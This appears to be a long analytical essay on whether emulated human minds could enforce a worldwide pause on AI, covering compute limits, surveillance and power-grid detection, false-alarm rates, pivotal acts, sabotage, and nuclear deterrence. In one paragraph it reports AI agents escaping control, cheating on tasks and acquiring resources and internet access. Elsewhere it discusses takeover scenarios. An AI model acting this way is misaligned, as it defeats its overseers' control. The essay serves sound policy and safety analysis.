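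Memory access and communication between chips are also improving more slowly than processing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the speed at which they can send data to each other 1.4-fold. Andregg (2023), in *How much compute is needed to run a human brain emulation*, also considers the connections a significant challenge, but he suspects that the whole task is easier than people assume if a model of the brain's circuits is enough.

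The distance between chips limits the other extreme, a few very fast minds. A standard simulation updates every neuron and synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds of the brain's time. At a speed-up of 10,000, the computer has 10 nanoseconds for each update, in which light travels three metres. Distant chips could exchange messages less often, because real neurons take around a millisecond to pass on a signal. At the same speed-up, that millisecond lasts only 100 nanoseconds, in which light travels 30 metres. Messages between machines in existing clusters typically take a microsecond or more. Speed-ups much above 1,000 would therefore need more compact hardware than anybody now uses, even if the world had plenty of chips.

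Given these limits, if *c* is 10^18, running a few hundred minds at a few tens of times human speed is a more realistic use of 10^22 operations per second than running 10,000 minds at human speed or one mind at 10,000 times human speed.

Even that estimate could be too high. The human-scale simulation of 2024 needed 14,000 processors to reach 1/120th of natural speed. If speed rose in proportion to the number of processors, a real-time simulation would need 1.7 million of them, and ten million H100s would support about six such brains. This comparison is pessimistic, since those processors may have been weaker than H100s and the software was at an early stage. But the simulation is the only measurement at that scale, and its performance was far below what hardware specifications suggest.

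Better software could move the estimate far in the other direction. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, which Zanichelli and colleagues think could cut the required compute by a few orders of magnitude. The saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once, and neurons with realistic ion channels fit the method poorly because their state changes continuously. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* describes a comparable case from ordinary AI, in which the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while its raw compute grew only 2.6 times.

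### What a fast mind still has to wait for

A fast emulation gains time for anything it can do by thinking alone. It can read a company's entire correspondence in less than a morning, follow a long chain of reasoning that cannot be split among several people, or plan a response to every answer a government might give. But aircraft, courts, building sites and human officials keep their usual pace. At a speed-up of 10,000, a ten-hour flight lasts about 11 subjective years and a one-day wait for a reply lasts about 27. Ordinary computers don't speed up either, so a database search that takes one second keeps the emulation waiting for nearly three subjective hours.

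Operators can spare an emulation the boredom by slowing it down or stopping it until something happens, which also frees hardware for others. They cannot shorten the job that way. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the maximum gain. If a fraction *p* of a job's original time consists of thinking, and only the thinking gets *S* times faster, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

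1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*S*)

An investigation might take a human team 100 days, with 90 spent on reading and planning and ten on travel, deliveries and waiting for answers. At 1,000 times human speed, the 90 days shrink to about two hours, and the job takes a little over ten days. At 10,000 times, they shrink to 13 minutes, but the job still takes about ten days. The job gets done just under ten times faster in both cases, although the faster team uses ten times the hardware. If thinking made up 99 percent of the work, the job would be done 91 times faster at the lower speed and 99 times faster at the higher one. If thinking made up half the work, the job could not be done more than twice as fast at any speed.

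The law treats the slow steps as fixed, but emulations with years to plan could shorten them. They could replace a visit with a camera, send a hundred requests at once, or order equipment in advance. This might cut ten days of waiting to two, but they would still have to wait for people.

Whether this matters depends on the opponent. People secretly building a data centre face the same slow deliveries and construction, so an enforcer who needs ten days to respond may well be in time. An AI that is already running can act as fast as its hardware allows, and the enforcers' fast thinking would help against it mainly with what they could do over a network.

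### The speeds Hanson expected

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, gives the most detailed account of how emulations would choose their speeds. He assumes a competitive economy in which emulations earn little more than the cost of their hardware, and he thinks that this cost stays roughly proportional to speed up to at least a million times human speed. (At that speed the milliseconds between neurons become nanoseconds, so the whole machine would have to be about the size of a brain.)

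He nevertheless expects a typical speed of only about 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, emulations within 15 kilometres of each other can meet comfortably in virtual reality, because the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time. They could therefore work with colleagues anywhere in a city without moving their hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, the distance falls to 1.5 kilometres. A message to the far side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds, which would feel like 22 minutes to an emulation at that speed, so communication between continents in a worldwide force of very fast officers would be more like exchanging letters than having a conversation.

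Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast, because a fast manager can coordinate more tasks and supervise more people. Emulations also need to match the speed of those they work with, so he expects speeds to cluster at levels about eight times apart, with higher status at the faster levels. The natural body for a mind at 1,000 times human speed is about a millimetre tall, because a human-sized robot would seem to respond very slowly to its commands. An emulation that questions suspects or drives a full-sized robot would do better at close to normal human speed.

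An enforcement agency would have less reason than Hanson's firms to minimise costs, but it would face the same physical limits. It would probably want a few fast planners at headquarters and many slow officers elsewhere. Each planner running at 1,000 times human speed would use as much of the budget as a thousand of those officers.

Faster planners would also need replacing sooner. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible with experience and, after a few subjective centuries, to be unable to compete with younger ones. At 10,000 times human speed, three subjective centuries pass in 11 days. The agency would have to keep replacing its fastest planners with copies from an earlier saved state, who would know nothing about current cases. However, even a handover lasting a subjective year would take less than an hour of real time.

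### How fast could the population grow?

The first emulations might be too few to police anything, and the important question would then be how soon there could be more. Hanson and Shulman argued about this on a blog in November 2008, in an exchange reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, took part as well.)

Hanson thought that dozens of groups would try to build emulations once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than $1 billion. The winner would probably lead by no more than a year. It would then make its emulations cheaper by taking shortcuts in the simulation and checking that the emulations stayed sane. He expected this to improve efficiency by several orders of magnitude before further gains became hard to find. Most of the later gains would come from thousands of small improvements,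 and information about them would leak to rivals. He therefore expected the economy to settle into a much faster rate of growth without any single project taking over the world.

Shulman replied that the winning project could use its emulations to improve emulation. Once a copy of a good engineer costs less than a good engineer's salary, the project is short only of hardware. He described the process with three quantities: *s*, the researcher-years already spent on improving the design; *h*, the project's hardware; and *e*, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge grows at the rate

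d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*

and *e* itself depends on *s*, because better knowledge makes emulations cheaper. The product *h* × *e* is the budget *C*/*c* again, so the two men were really disagreeing about how quickly *c* would fall and who would benefit.

Shulman pointed out that doubling stays steady only if *e* depends on *s* in one particular way. Progress becomes very slow with much less improvement per researcher-year, and explosive with ten times the hardware. He expected a government to supply that hardware from the nation's server farms, which could run "many millions of copies" at normal speed.

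His equation gives weaker support for an explosion than he suggested. Suppose *e* is proportional to *s* raised to the power *a*. If *a* is 1, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If *a* is more than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, until the project runs into some other limit. If *a* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer. Extra hardware speeds up all three cases, but it cannot turn the third into an explosion. Whether an explosion occurs depends on *a*, which nobody has measured for emulations.

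Hanson's main objection was that a project using its emulations for research gives up what it could earn by renting them out, so it in effect pays the market price for them like anybody else. Rivals with money can invest in research too, so an advantage in making emulations need not give the project an advantage in making them cheaper. Shulman answered that there is no market price until the secret gets out, because nobody else can run a cost-effective emulation, and that the owner meanwhile gets far more research for its money than its rivals do. Shulman seems right about that period, but Hanson has a good case that it would be short unless a government took over the project and kept its secrets.

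For enforcement, Shulman's starting point matters more than either argument. He begins when an emulation costs less than a skilled worker. At a *c* of 10^18, an emulation would cost $16 million a year, about a hundred times too much to meet that condition. At a *c* of 10^16, it would cost about $160,000 a year, and 10^22 operations per second would run a million emulations at normal speed if they had enough memory. Enforcers that had to arrive before advanced AI would probably be working while emulations were still expensive, so there would be few of them and little prospect of quickly adding more.

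Making emulations more efficient could itself be dangerous. Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could make them even a thousand times more efficient without understanding how they worked, and thought that a team with that understanding could also make them smarter. Shulman asked Hanson whether a million copies, thinking a thousand times faster than people, could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month. Running them would take 100,000 times the compute in the examples above if *c* were 10^18, but only a hundred times if it were 10^15. A force large enough to watch the whole world would be more than large enough to do this research, so a pause would have to bind its enforcers too.

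## Could they find every banned AI project?

If hardware became cheap enough, a government could adopt Shulman's scheme and fill its police and bureaucracy with regularly reset copies of one trusted emulation, perhaps with one copy for every other resident. To check that the emulation was trustworthy, the government could test copies exhaustively, observe them in staged situations, and inspect the running software for signs of disloyalty. Such a force could uphold any law, from a weapons ban to a constitution, so a government could use it against banned AI projects or against its critics.

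The regular resets would make the copies worse detectives. An officer who has watched a laboratory for a year notices when its staff start working nights, but a copy fresh from its saved state has never seen the place. Its predecessor could leave notes, or the agency could take a new saved state after each month on the job. But the new saved state would also preserve any change of loyalty that the resets were supposed to remove.

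Each copy would also need something to monitor, such as a camera feed or a stream of messages. The best-known account of what it would take to provide this is in a paper that doesn't discuss emulations.

### Cameras, officers and operating systems

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that continued progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.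 Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. If it is, he argues, general protection requires both strong global governance and extremely effective preventive policing, which stops people before they act.

Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device that everybody wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in many directions. Software interprets the sound and pictures in real time and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. Encryption would give little protection, because the cameras would record what people typed. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output. For 8 billion people, that is $1.1 trillion a year.

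That budget would not cover many emulated officers. If an emulation costs $16 million a year to run, $140 buys less than five minutes of its time; at $160,000 a year, it buys just under eight hours. In any affordable version, ordinary software would do nearly all the monitoring, and the officers would see only what it passed on. Emulations could improve the officers' judgement, but they could not catch anything the software missed.

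In his draft on uploads, Turchin proposes an AI police force that would run as the operating system of most computers, forming a worldwide surveillance system. In a companion draft, he adds that the police would install their tools in every research centre capable of building dangerous AI and look for early signs of it. As a precedent, he cites New Orleans, where police used software from the data-analysis company Palantir to identify potential offenders from their activity on social networks. Turchin thinks AI police would do much the same work as today's intelligence agencies, but without blind spots. He then admits that overcentralized systems often have a blind spot at their own centre, and suggests a decentralized network or general transparency instead.

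An operating system can reveal more about a training run than a camera around a researcher's neck, but only on computers that run it. A covert project would install a different one, and a government with its own chip industry could refuse the system altogether, so the police would be unable to monitor the computers they most wanted to see.

Neither proposal has won general support. Bostrom takes no overall position on whether the world should build his system. In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) weighs its costs and benefits and opposes it under current conditions. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls it an extreme solution but asks whether better design could produce "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophes while guaranteeing at least today's liberties. He does not yet have a design, and he thinks designers have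 hardly explored the possibility because most surveillance systems have served the regimes that built them.

According to Bostrom, whether police can prevent a dangerous act depends on how long it takes, how visible it is, and whether they can tell it from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. Large AI projects give police time to intervene, since training a model takes weeks or months, but they can be hard to see and hard to distinguish from acceptable activity.

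### More eyes or better evidence

Inspectors can miss a project because nobody has examined the evidence, or because no evidence exists in a form anyone can examine. Adding emulations would solve only the first problem. They could read millions of emails, compare shipping records with customs declarations, or check a company's code line by line. A single fast emulation might also notice connections between documents that a human team would divide among twenty people.

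*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could possibly hide a working data centre on the seabed completely, but that satellites would be much more likely to catch its construction or maintenance if analysts actively watched cable-laying ships and fabrication yards. A large population of patient emulations would do this tedious daily work well. Once the data centre was running, though, satellite images would show them only the sea, except during maintenance.

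Electricity records are more revealing, though someone eventually has to inspect the suspected sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied how small a hidden group of chips could be detected through the US power grid. Sixteen H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 households. A group with its own meter would be easy to spot, because very few businesses use that much power so steadily. The Canadian utility BC Hydro has already used a similar method to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. It compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers paid for, and eventually cut the thefts by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that each of those sites used about as much power as sixteen H100s.

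An operator can get around this method by putting the chips behind the meter of a factory or office that uses at least five times as much power as they do. The grid data then look normal, so inspectors have to visit buildings that could be hiding chips. Parshall finds that in many scenarios the United States would need about 30,000 visits a year, about as many as its workplace safety agency makes now. If each inspector made 100 visits a year, 300 inspectors could make them all. Emulations would add little, since each would need a robot body and the same legal right to enter the building as a human inspector.

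A government running a banned project could withhold the evidence of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. A state could perhaps run a large secret data centre from such a reactor, and no electricity company would have a record of it. Bostrom also doubts that domestic surveillance would help much when the danger comes from states themselves. A government with a secret project would control the surveillance, and even a million emulated analysts could not read files it withheld.

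A dangerous idea would be the hardest thing to detect. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A camera around his neck would not have revealed the idea. Three researchers who found a much cheaper way to train a powerful AI might likewise leave nothing more suspicious than a page of algebra. They would still need chips to use it, so the watchers would have a second chance to catch them, although a weaker one if the method needed only a few chips.

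People who know about a project often provide better evidence than sensors do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programmes could still work if developers split their training among many small sites, because such a scattered network would probably need many accomplices. A few friends who have only an idea would not need any. Emulations would therefore improve the odds of catching a large project that leaves records and employs many people. They would help much less against a state that controls its own records or a small group that is still thinking, so they could not be sure of finding every project.

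### Eight hundred thousand false alarms

The watchers would also flag innocent people. Suppose they monitor 8 billion people, of whom 1,000 work on covert AI projects. They flag all 1,000, and over a year they wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000. That error rate would be excellent for any method of judging people, but it would still produce 800,000 false alarms.

More generally, suppose that a fraction *g* of the population is guilty, and that the watchers flag a fraction *d* of the guilty and a fraction *f* of the innocent. The chance that a flagged person is guilty is

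*g* × *d* / (*g* × *d* + (1 − *g*) × *f*)

In the example, *g* is 1 in 8 million, *d* is 1 and *f* is 1 in 10,000, so the chance is about 0.12 percent, or one in 800. Bostrom mentions the extreme measure of locking up anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks that after losing a few cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In this example, a single flag falls far below even that 1 percent threshold.

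The flags would be useful only as a list of people to investigate, and an ordinary government agency could do that work sooner and more cheaply than emulations could. If each case took five days, about 18,000 human staff could clear the list in a year of 220 working days. Turchin puts the staff of the US National Security Agency at around 40,000. Clearing the list in a year would take about 11,000 emulations working without a break, slightly more than the 10,000 that 10^22 operations per second could support at 10^18 each.

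The quality of the second check matters more than how many people carry it out. Suppose this check also catches all the guilty and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. If its mistakes are independent of the first observer's, only 80 of the 800,000 innocent people remain flagged, and 93 percent of the people still flagged are guilty.

A copy of the first observer, reading the same file, would not give an independent opinion. If the original person distrusts anybody who encrypts their messages, or regularly misreads jokes in Korean, the copy will too. Let *r* be the share of the first observer's false alarms that the second repeats for reasons of this sort. If its other mistakes are independent, the number of innocent people still under suspicion is

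800,000 × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/10,000)

| False alarms that the second observer repeats (*r*) | Innocent people still flagged | Chance that a flagged person is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 93% |
| 1% | 8,079 | 11% |
| 10% | 80,072 | 1.2% |
| 50% | 400,040 | 0.25% |
| All | 800,000 | 0.12% |

Nobody has measured *r* for emulations, but it would have to be tiny for a copy to be much use as a second opinion. If the copy repeats one false alarm in a hundred, the number of innocent people left on the list rises a hundredfold. This complicates Shulman's scheme, in which the copies are trustworthy because they start with the same motives and dispositions and are reset to keep them that way, since preserving a person's character more faithfully also preserves more of that person's errors.

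Copies of the same emulation can still correct each other's lapses of attention, which vary from one run to the next. An emulation of a different person would be a better second observer, and a different kind of evidence would be better still, because a power reading and a former employee's testimony can both mislead, but seldom for the same reason.

Shared errors would also help covert workers escape. If two independent checks each catch 90 percent of the 1,000 covert workers, and the police act only on people flagged by both, 190 escape. Even so, the police would catch about 16 members of a 20-person project, and any of them might talk. But the members would share a cover story, and a story that deceived one copy would probably deceive the other copies too.

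There are far fewer data centres to watch than people, but instruments have lasting errors too. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a way to detect training from a data centre's power use. Chips in a training run alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five-minute readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A day has 288 such readings, so police who raided after every alarm would raid an honest data centre about three times a day. By combining a whole day's readings, Kimpson and colleagues cut the false-alarm rate to one in a thousand and still caught at least 87 percent of the runs that used the best disguise they had found. But any other machine with a similar rhythm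 also sets off the alarm, and watching it for longer does not help because the rhythm continues.

### Telling banned work from permitted work

The calculations so far assume everyone agrees who the 1,000 guilty people are. But no instrument can measure how dangerous an AI project is, so the watchers would need a rule based on something they could observe.

A limit on computing power is the easiest rule to check, but it would stop a large, harmless weather model and permit a small training run that used a better method. A limit on what the AI can do is closer to what the parties care about, but testers cannot measure an AI's abilities until somebody has built it. A rule about purpose would require the watchers to judge what researchers intend. Human-like minds are arguably most useful for this, since reading code alongside the correspondence about it may reveal an intention that a power meter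 cannot detect, but mistakes about intent are also the hardest to prove.

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) argues that the difficulty lies in knowledge itself, because any sufficiently deep understanding of the world can serve both good and bad ends. Biologists who learn how a virus evades the immune system can use that knowledge to deliver gene therapy or to make a deadlier virus. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are so close together that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". In AI, a method that helps a medical program reason through a difficult diagnosis might help a banned system reason about anything else.

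Policing could still be useful. Nielsen also points out that surveillance is important to nuclear, aviation and fire safety. But nuclear inspectors can look for highly enriched uranium, which has few peaceful uses, whereas a banned AI project may use the same model of chip as a hospital's data centre.

Disagreement about the rule could easily cause more trouble than mistakes about the facts. Suppose a million people do AI research with their governments' permission, and two competent judges who see the same evidence disagree about 2 percent of them. That leaves 20,000 disputed researchers, twenty times the number in covert projects. A second check can clear false alarms, but a third judge cannot clear these researchers, because nobody has made a factual mistake. If the police act whenever either judge objects, they stop all 20,000. If they act only when both object, anyone who wants to build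 dangerous AI has a strong incentive to design a project that the judges will disagree about.

Bostrom largely avoids this problem because his policing targets acts that more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose, such as destroying a city. Far fewer people strongly oppose AI research, and employers, customers and governments would support many of the researchers whose work was in dispute. Copies of one emulation would at least apply the rule consistently, so a laboratory could find out in advance what they would allow. But they would all apply one person's reading of the rule, and a government that read it differently would regard many of their correct alarms as false.

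## Could they force projects to stop without the agreement of states?

After a banned data centre is found, somebody still has to make its owners turn it off. If their government wants the project to continue, somebody has to overcome the government as well. States might consent to being policed, which would make enforcement easier, but a guardian like Goertzel's or Turchin's would have to deal with the states that refused.

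### What counts as a pivotal act

Writers on AI alignment strictly define a "pivotal act" as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, they use the term for an action that determines whether humanity gets through the development of AI safely, or that greatly raises its chances of doing so.

The people who coined the term defined it strictly because they expected researchers and grant-seekers to stretch it. Almost any useful work has some distant connection with AI risk. A paper on driverless lorries, for example, could pass for work on human survival, because the lorries might put drivers out of work, which might slow the economy, which might make countries more hostile and so lead to an AI arms race. Under the strict definition, even an action that raised the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 percent would be welcome but not pivotal.

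They compare AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences. Dealing 1 percent more slowly makes no real difference. A joker that kept any ace from ever coming up would make an enormous one, though not necessarily for the better. A force of emulations that closed every dangerous AI project and kept them all closed would be a joker of this kind. A force that closed three data centres and delayed the field by a few months would not. (One standard example of a pivotal act is running fifty uploaded researchers at 10,000 times human speed, but it qualifies because of their research, not because they police anybody.)

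A commenter on *If we solve alignment do we die anyway*, a LessWrong post, points out that people use the same term for taking control of the world forever and for preventing any other AGI from taking control for the foreseeable future. A pause requires only the second, which the commenter thinks might be much easier.

### Why a weak system might not be enough

Yudkowsky thinks that even this takes a dangerous amount of power. He expects that two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five more will be able to as well, so it does little good for the first group to make its own AI safe unless it also stops the others. He argues that it cannot stop them today because they do not want to be stopped and are roughly as capable as it is, so it needs a system that can do things it cannot do itself.

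His usual example of a large enough task is burning all GPUs, the graphics processors that run AI. He does not recommend this, and calls it a mild overestimate of the power required. But a system anywhere near that powerful could also do many other things, so it would not be "passively safe", his phrase for a system too weak to do much harm whatever its goals. Its builders would have to rely on its design to keep it from doing harm, as the operators of a nuclear reactor rely on controls that must never fail. He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that no system weak enough to be passively safe could stop rival laboratories. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes the argument in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) and agrees with this part of it.

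A force of emulations strong enough to shut down a project that a government is defending would not be passively safe, even if each emulation had only human-level intelligence. The same is true of an army, whose soldiers all have human-level intelligence. One emulation running at normal speed on a computer with no network connection is about as dangerous as a clever prisoner, and could do about as little to close a data centre in another country. The force gets its power from numbers and speed, and by the time it can shut down a defended project, it is a match for that government's army and intelligence services.

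With emulations, the danger lies in the organisation rather than in a single mind. This is probably an improvement, since people have thousands of years of experience with armies and none with superintelligences. Operators can also keep the organisation small or divide it into units that cannot act alone. But making the force easier to overpower also makes it a worse enforcer, because if its host government could easily defeat it, another government of similar size probably could too.

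Organisations also do things that nobody would predict from their members. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that escaped control at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The agents coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, put pressure on one another, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves. They were language models, so their behaviour is only weak evidence about emulated people. But people in large groups also follow leaders into things they would not do alone, and testing emulations one at a time would not show how ten thousand of them behave together.

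Yudkowsky's argument fits companies better than states. A company cannot stop its rivals, but a great power with long-range missiles could already destroy many of the large data centres abroad and is unwilling to accept the consequences. In 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike (MIRI, *Refining MAIM*, 2025). Emulations would help a great power only if they made the consequences easier to bear, for example by making the action quieter, more precise or harder to punish.

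The emulations could instead leave the other projects alone and defend the world against whatever those projects produce. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that this would fail in many scenarios even if the defenders were powerful, well-meaning AGIs. Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may have too few resources, and people may not trust them enough to let them act. Byrnes thinks the only workable options may be extreme: forcibly preventing anybody from building AGI, using friendly AGIs that do not accept correction from people, or building an enormous defence system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe. He considers all of these unlikely to happen.

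Emulations might partly solve the problem of trust, since people may be more willing to rely on a human character they know. Emulations would not make defence easier relative to attack. They would also face the choice behind Byrnes's second option. A force that needs human permission for every step loses most of its speed, but people may be unable to correct one that can act without permission.

### One actor or many

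Critch objects to pivotal acts mainly because planning one does harm before anybody carries it out. In an earlier post he considered an organisation that plans to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by hacking, sabotage or threats. Its rivals would learn of the plan, fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and take more risks to get to AGI first. The organisation would have to hire people willing to break into other companies and ignore national borders, and it would have reason to worry that one of them might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company. Colleagues who see the outside world as an enemy also tend to become suspicious of one another. If the organisation obtained a powerful technology, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before anybody could stop them.

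An emulation project would probably need decades and thousands of staff, so it would bear these burdens for a long time. It would also have an unusual version of the hiring problem, because volunteering to become a world police force may be a bad sign in a person, and the operators would copy that person thousands of times.

Critch does not think the first group to build AGI has to stop the others by itself. He thinks a company will probably have surprising capabilities well before it builds AGI, and that it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who will then support regulation. He agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, but he does not want AI developers to plan for using them.

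Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do part of the work. As a simplified example, he imagines an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices stands ready to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. The devices would use electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that damage electronics. Building this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the devices in their own territories. Critch does not predict that the process would succeed, but he thinks it would be safer than a pivotal act, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would see a single group preparing to change everything at once.

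Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking how the "world global dictatorship" that would run the pulse devices would monitor every computer, what violence it would use against countries that refused, whether it would kill political leaders who resisted, and who would control the drones. He wrote that he had chosen to talk about burning GPUs to be frank that such plans are frightening. Nobody can judge whether a vaguer plan is as gentle as it sounds until somebody fills in the details.

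One reader thought that even a non-nuclear pulse weapon would need a chemical explosion, so a false alarm would in effect launch a missile, possibly into China or Russia. Another argued that a system able to recognise rogue AI would have to be complex, take in information from unsafe computers and receive regular updates, so a sufficiently capable AI could hack it. Emulated officers could reduce the risk of a false launch by checking an alarm before anything fired, but they would also be vulnerable to hacking, since they too would be complex software on general-purpose computers.

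Critch makes a good case that announcing a pivotal act makes the race worse. But his process is less coercive only for the states that join it. If a country installs no devices and runs whatever AI it likes, the participants must either let its projects continue or use force.

### Orders, chips, sabotage and bombs

A legal order is the mildest way to force a project to stop, but even a government dealing with a company on its own soil may find it slow. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether US authorities could stop an out-of-control AI by cutting off its electricity. It focuses on a relatively favourable case, a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this quickly. If the company did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to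 go to court. They might also have trouble locating the AI, and backup generators could keep it running. In two recent incidents, data centres that lost their grid connection kept operating with on-site power. Emulated lawyers could prepare the court papers in seconds, but a judge would still take as long as before to read them, and the order would have no force in a foreign country.

Enforcers can also cut off the supply of new chips. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the most advanced AI chips depend on fragile supply chains, which a powerful state could cut for months or even years. This kills nobody directly, but it could start a fight over the places where the chips come from. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race already raises the risk that a crisis over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced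 chips are made, will turn into a war. A blockade also leaves a project with the chips it already has. Only states with factories, ports and customs officers can impose one, so emulations could do little more than track the shipments.

Sabotage over a network suits fast emulations much better, since most of the work is thinking. But MIRI doubts that such sabotage can stop a project. Developers follow a model's progress closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. The essay also describes exercises its author watched, in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down but neither stopped, though the sample was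 small.

Whether sabotage delays a project or halts it depends on how often it succeeds. If a training run needs *T* days of undisturbed work, and every *m* days an attack destroys *d* days of progress, the run takes about

*T* × *m* / (*m* − *d*)

days. With a 100-day run and an attack each month that destroys ten days of work, the developers finish after 150 days. They never finish if each attack destroys at least as much work as they can do before the next one, for instance if an attack every ten days sets them back by ten days. A large force of fast emulations might find new weaknesses quickly enough to keep this up, which human saboteurs probably could not. The developers would respond by disconnecting the data centre from outside networks, and the attackers would then need somebody on the inside.

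The last resort is armed force. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists what China might do to stop an American project to build superintelligence, from cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, through assassinations and missile strikes, to nuclear weapons. He thinks China would be much less likely to take the more severe steps. An emulation could plan any of these actions, but for anything beyond cyberattacks it would need soldiers, aircraft or robots, and somebody to supply, fuel and repair them. A force without its own factory or airfield would have to get all this from a state.

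### The police would live in data centres too

Emulations depend on states even to survive, because they run on chips in buildings that need electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians. Even 10,000 emulations running at normal speed could need more electricity than New York City. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the data centres behind advanced AI are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. The data centres running the emulations would be at least as easy to find and attack as the projects the emulations were trying to close.

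The host government could stop the project without a missile by sending soldiers into the building to arrest the technicians and turn off the machines. The obstacles that Colgan and colleagues describe might delay a government that stayed within its own laws. Fast emulations could do a great deal of planning and persuading during even a short delay, but they would still need fuel for their generators.

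Operators could store saved states in several countries to protect the minds from permanent loss, but this would not keep the force at work, because a saved state needs a computer to run it and somebody would have to provide one. Moving the emulations at short notice would also be difficult. If one emulation takes up between 0.8 and 8 petabytes, sending a single copy over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take between 18 hours and a week.

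A force of emulations would need the agreement of at least one state, or would have to take one over first. If the host state agreed with its purpose, other governments would see the force as that state's weapon. If the host later withdrew its agreement, the force would have to close down or fight for its power supply. Fighting would mean software taking over a country, which is one of the outcomes a pause on AI is supposed to prevent.

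### What a nuclear-armed state could refuse

A small country might give in to sanctions or the threat of an air raid. But a country with nuclear weapons can keep inspectors out, run banned projects on its own chips, and threaten to destroy anyone who attacks those projects, including the country that hosts the enforcers.

The enforcers would need a decisive strategic advantage to overcome such a refusal. Turchin thinks that a nuclear power might get one from narrow AI alone. It might use the AI to calculate how to win a nuclear war, locate all of the enemy's warheads, plant malware in the enemy's nuclear command systems, or manufacture missiles and drones faster than anybody else. The winner might not have to fight, but he thinks it might have to show that it could disarm the others before they accepted inspections.

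Fast emulations could help with the planning and the codebreaking, but Turchin argues that narrow AI would be enough. He expects the advantage to last perhaps no more than a year. A country might not know that it had an advantage, because its rivals can be vague about their strength, as the Soviet Union was in 1947 when it hinted that it knew the secret of the atomic bomb. A smaller advantage would also make the takeover riskier and more violent. A pause enforced in this way would have to last well beyond a year.

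Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could neutralise a large nuclear arsenal before the other side noticed. A country can keep its nuclear command systems off every outside network, and an attempt to block the missiles physically would probably miss some. He thinks dozens of warheads might survive. If a country had 600 warheads and the enforcers disabled 95 percent, 30 would be left. Human-level minds would probably do worse than a superintelligence.

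Threats might not work either. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports 21 simulated nuclear crises between language models. After a model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponent backed down in only 4 of 28 cases. These games are a poor guide to what governments would do, but they give a reason to doubt that the other side's AI agents would yield if today's AI agents replaced emulated officers.

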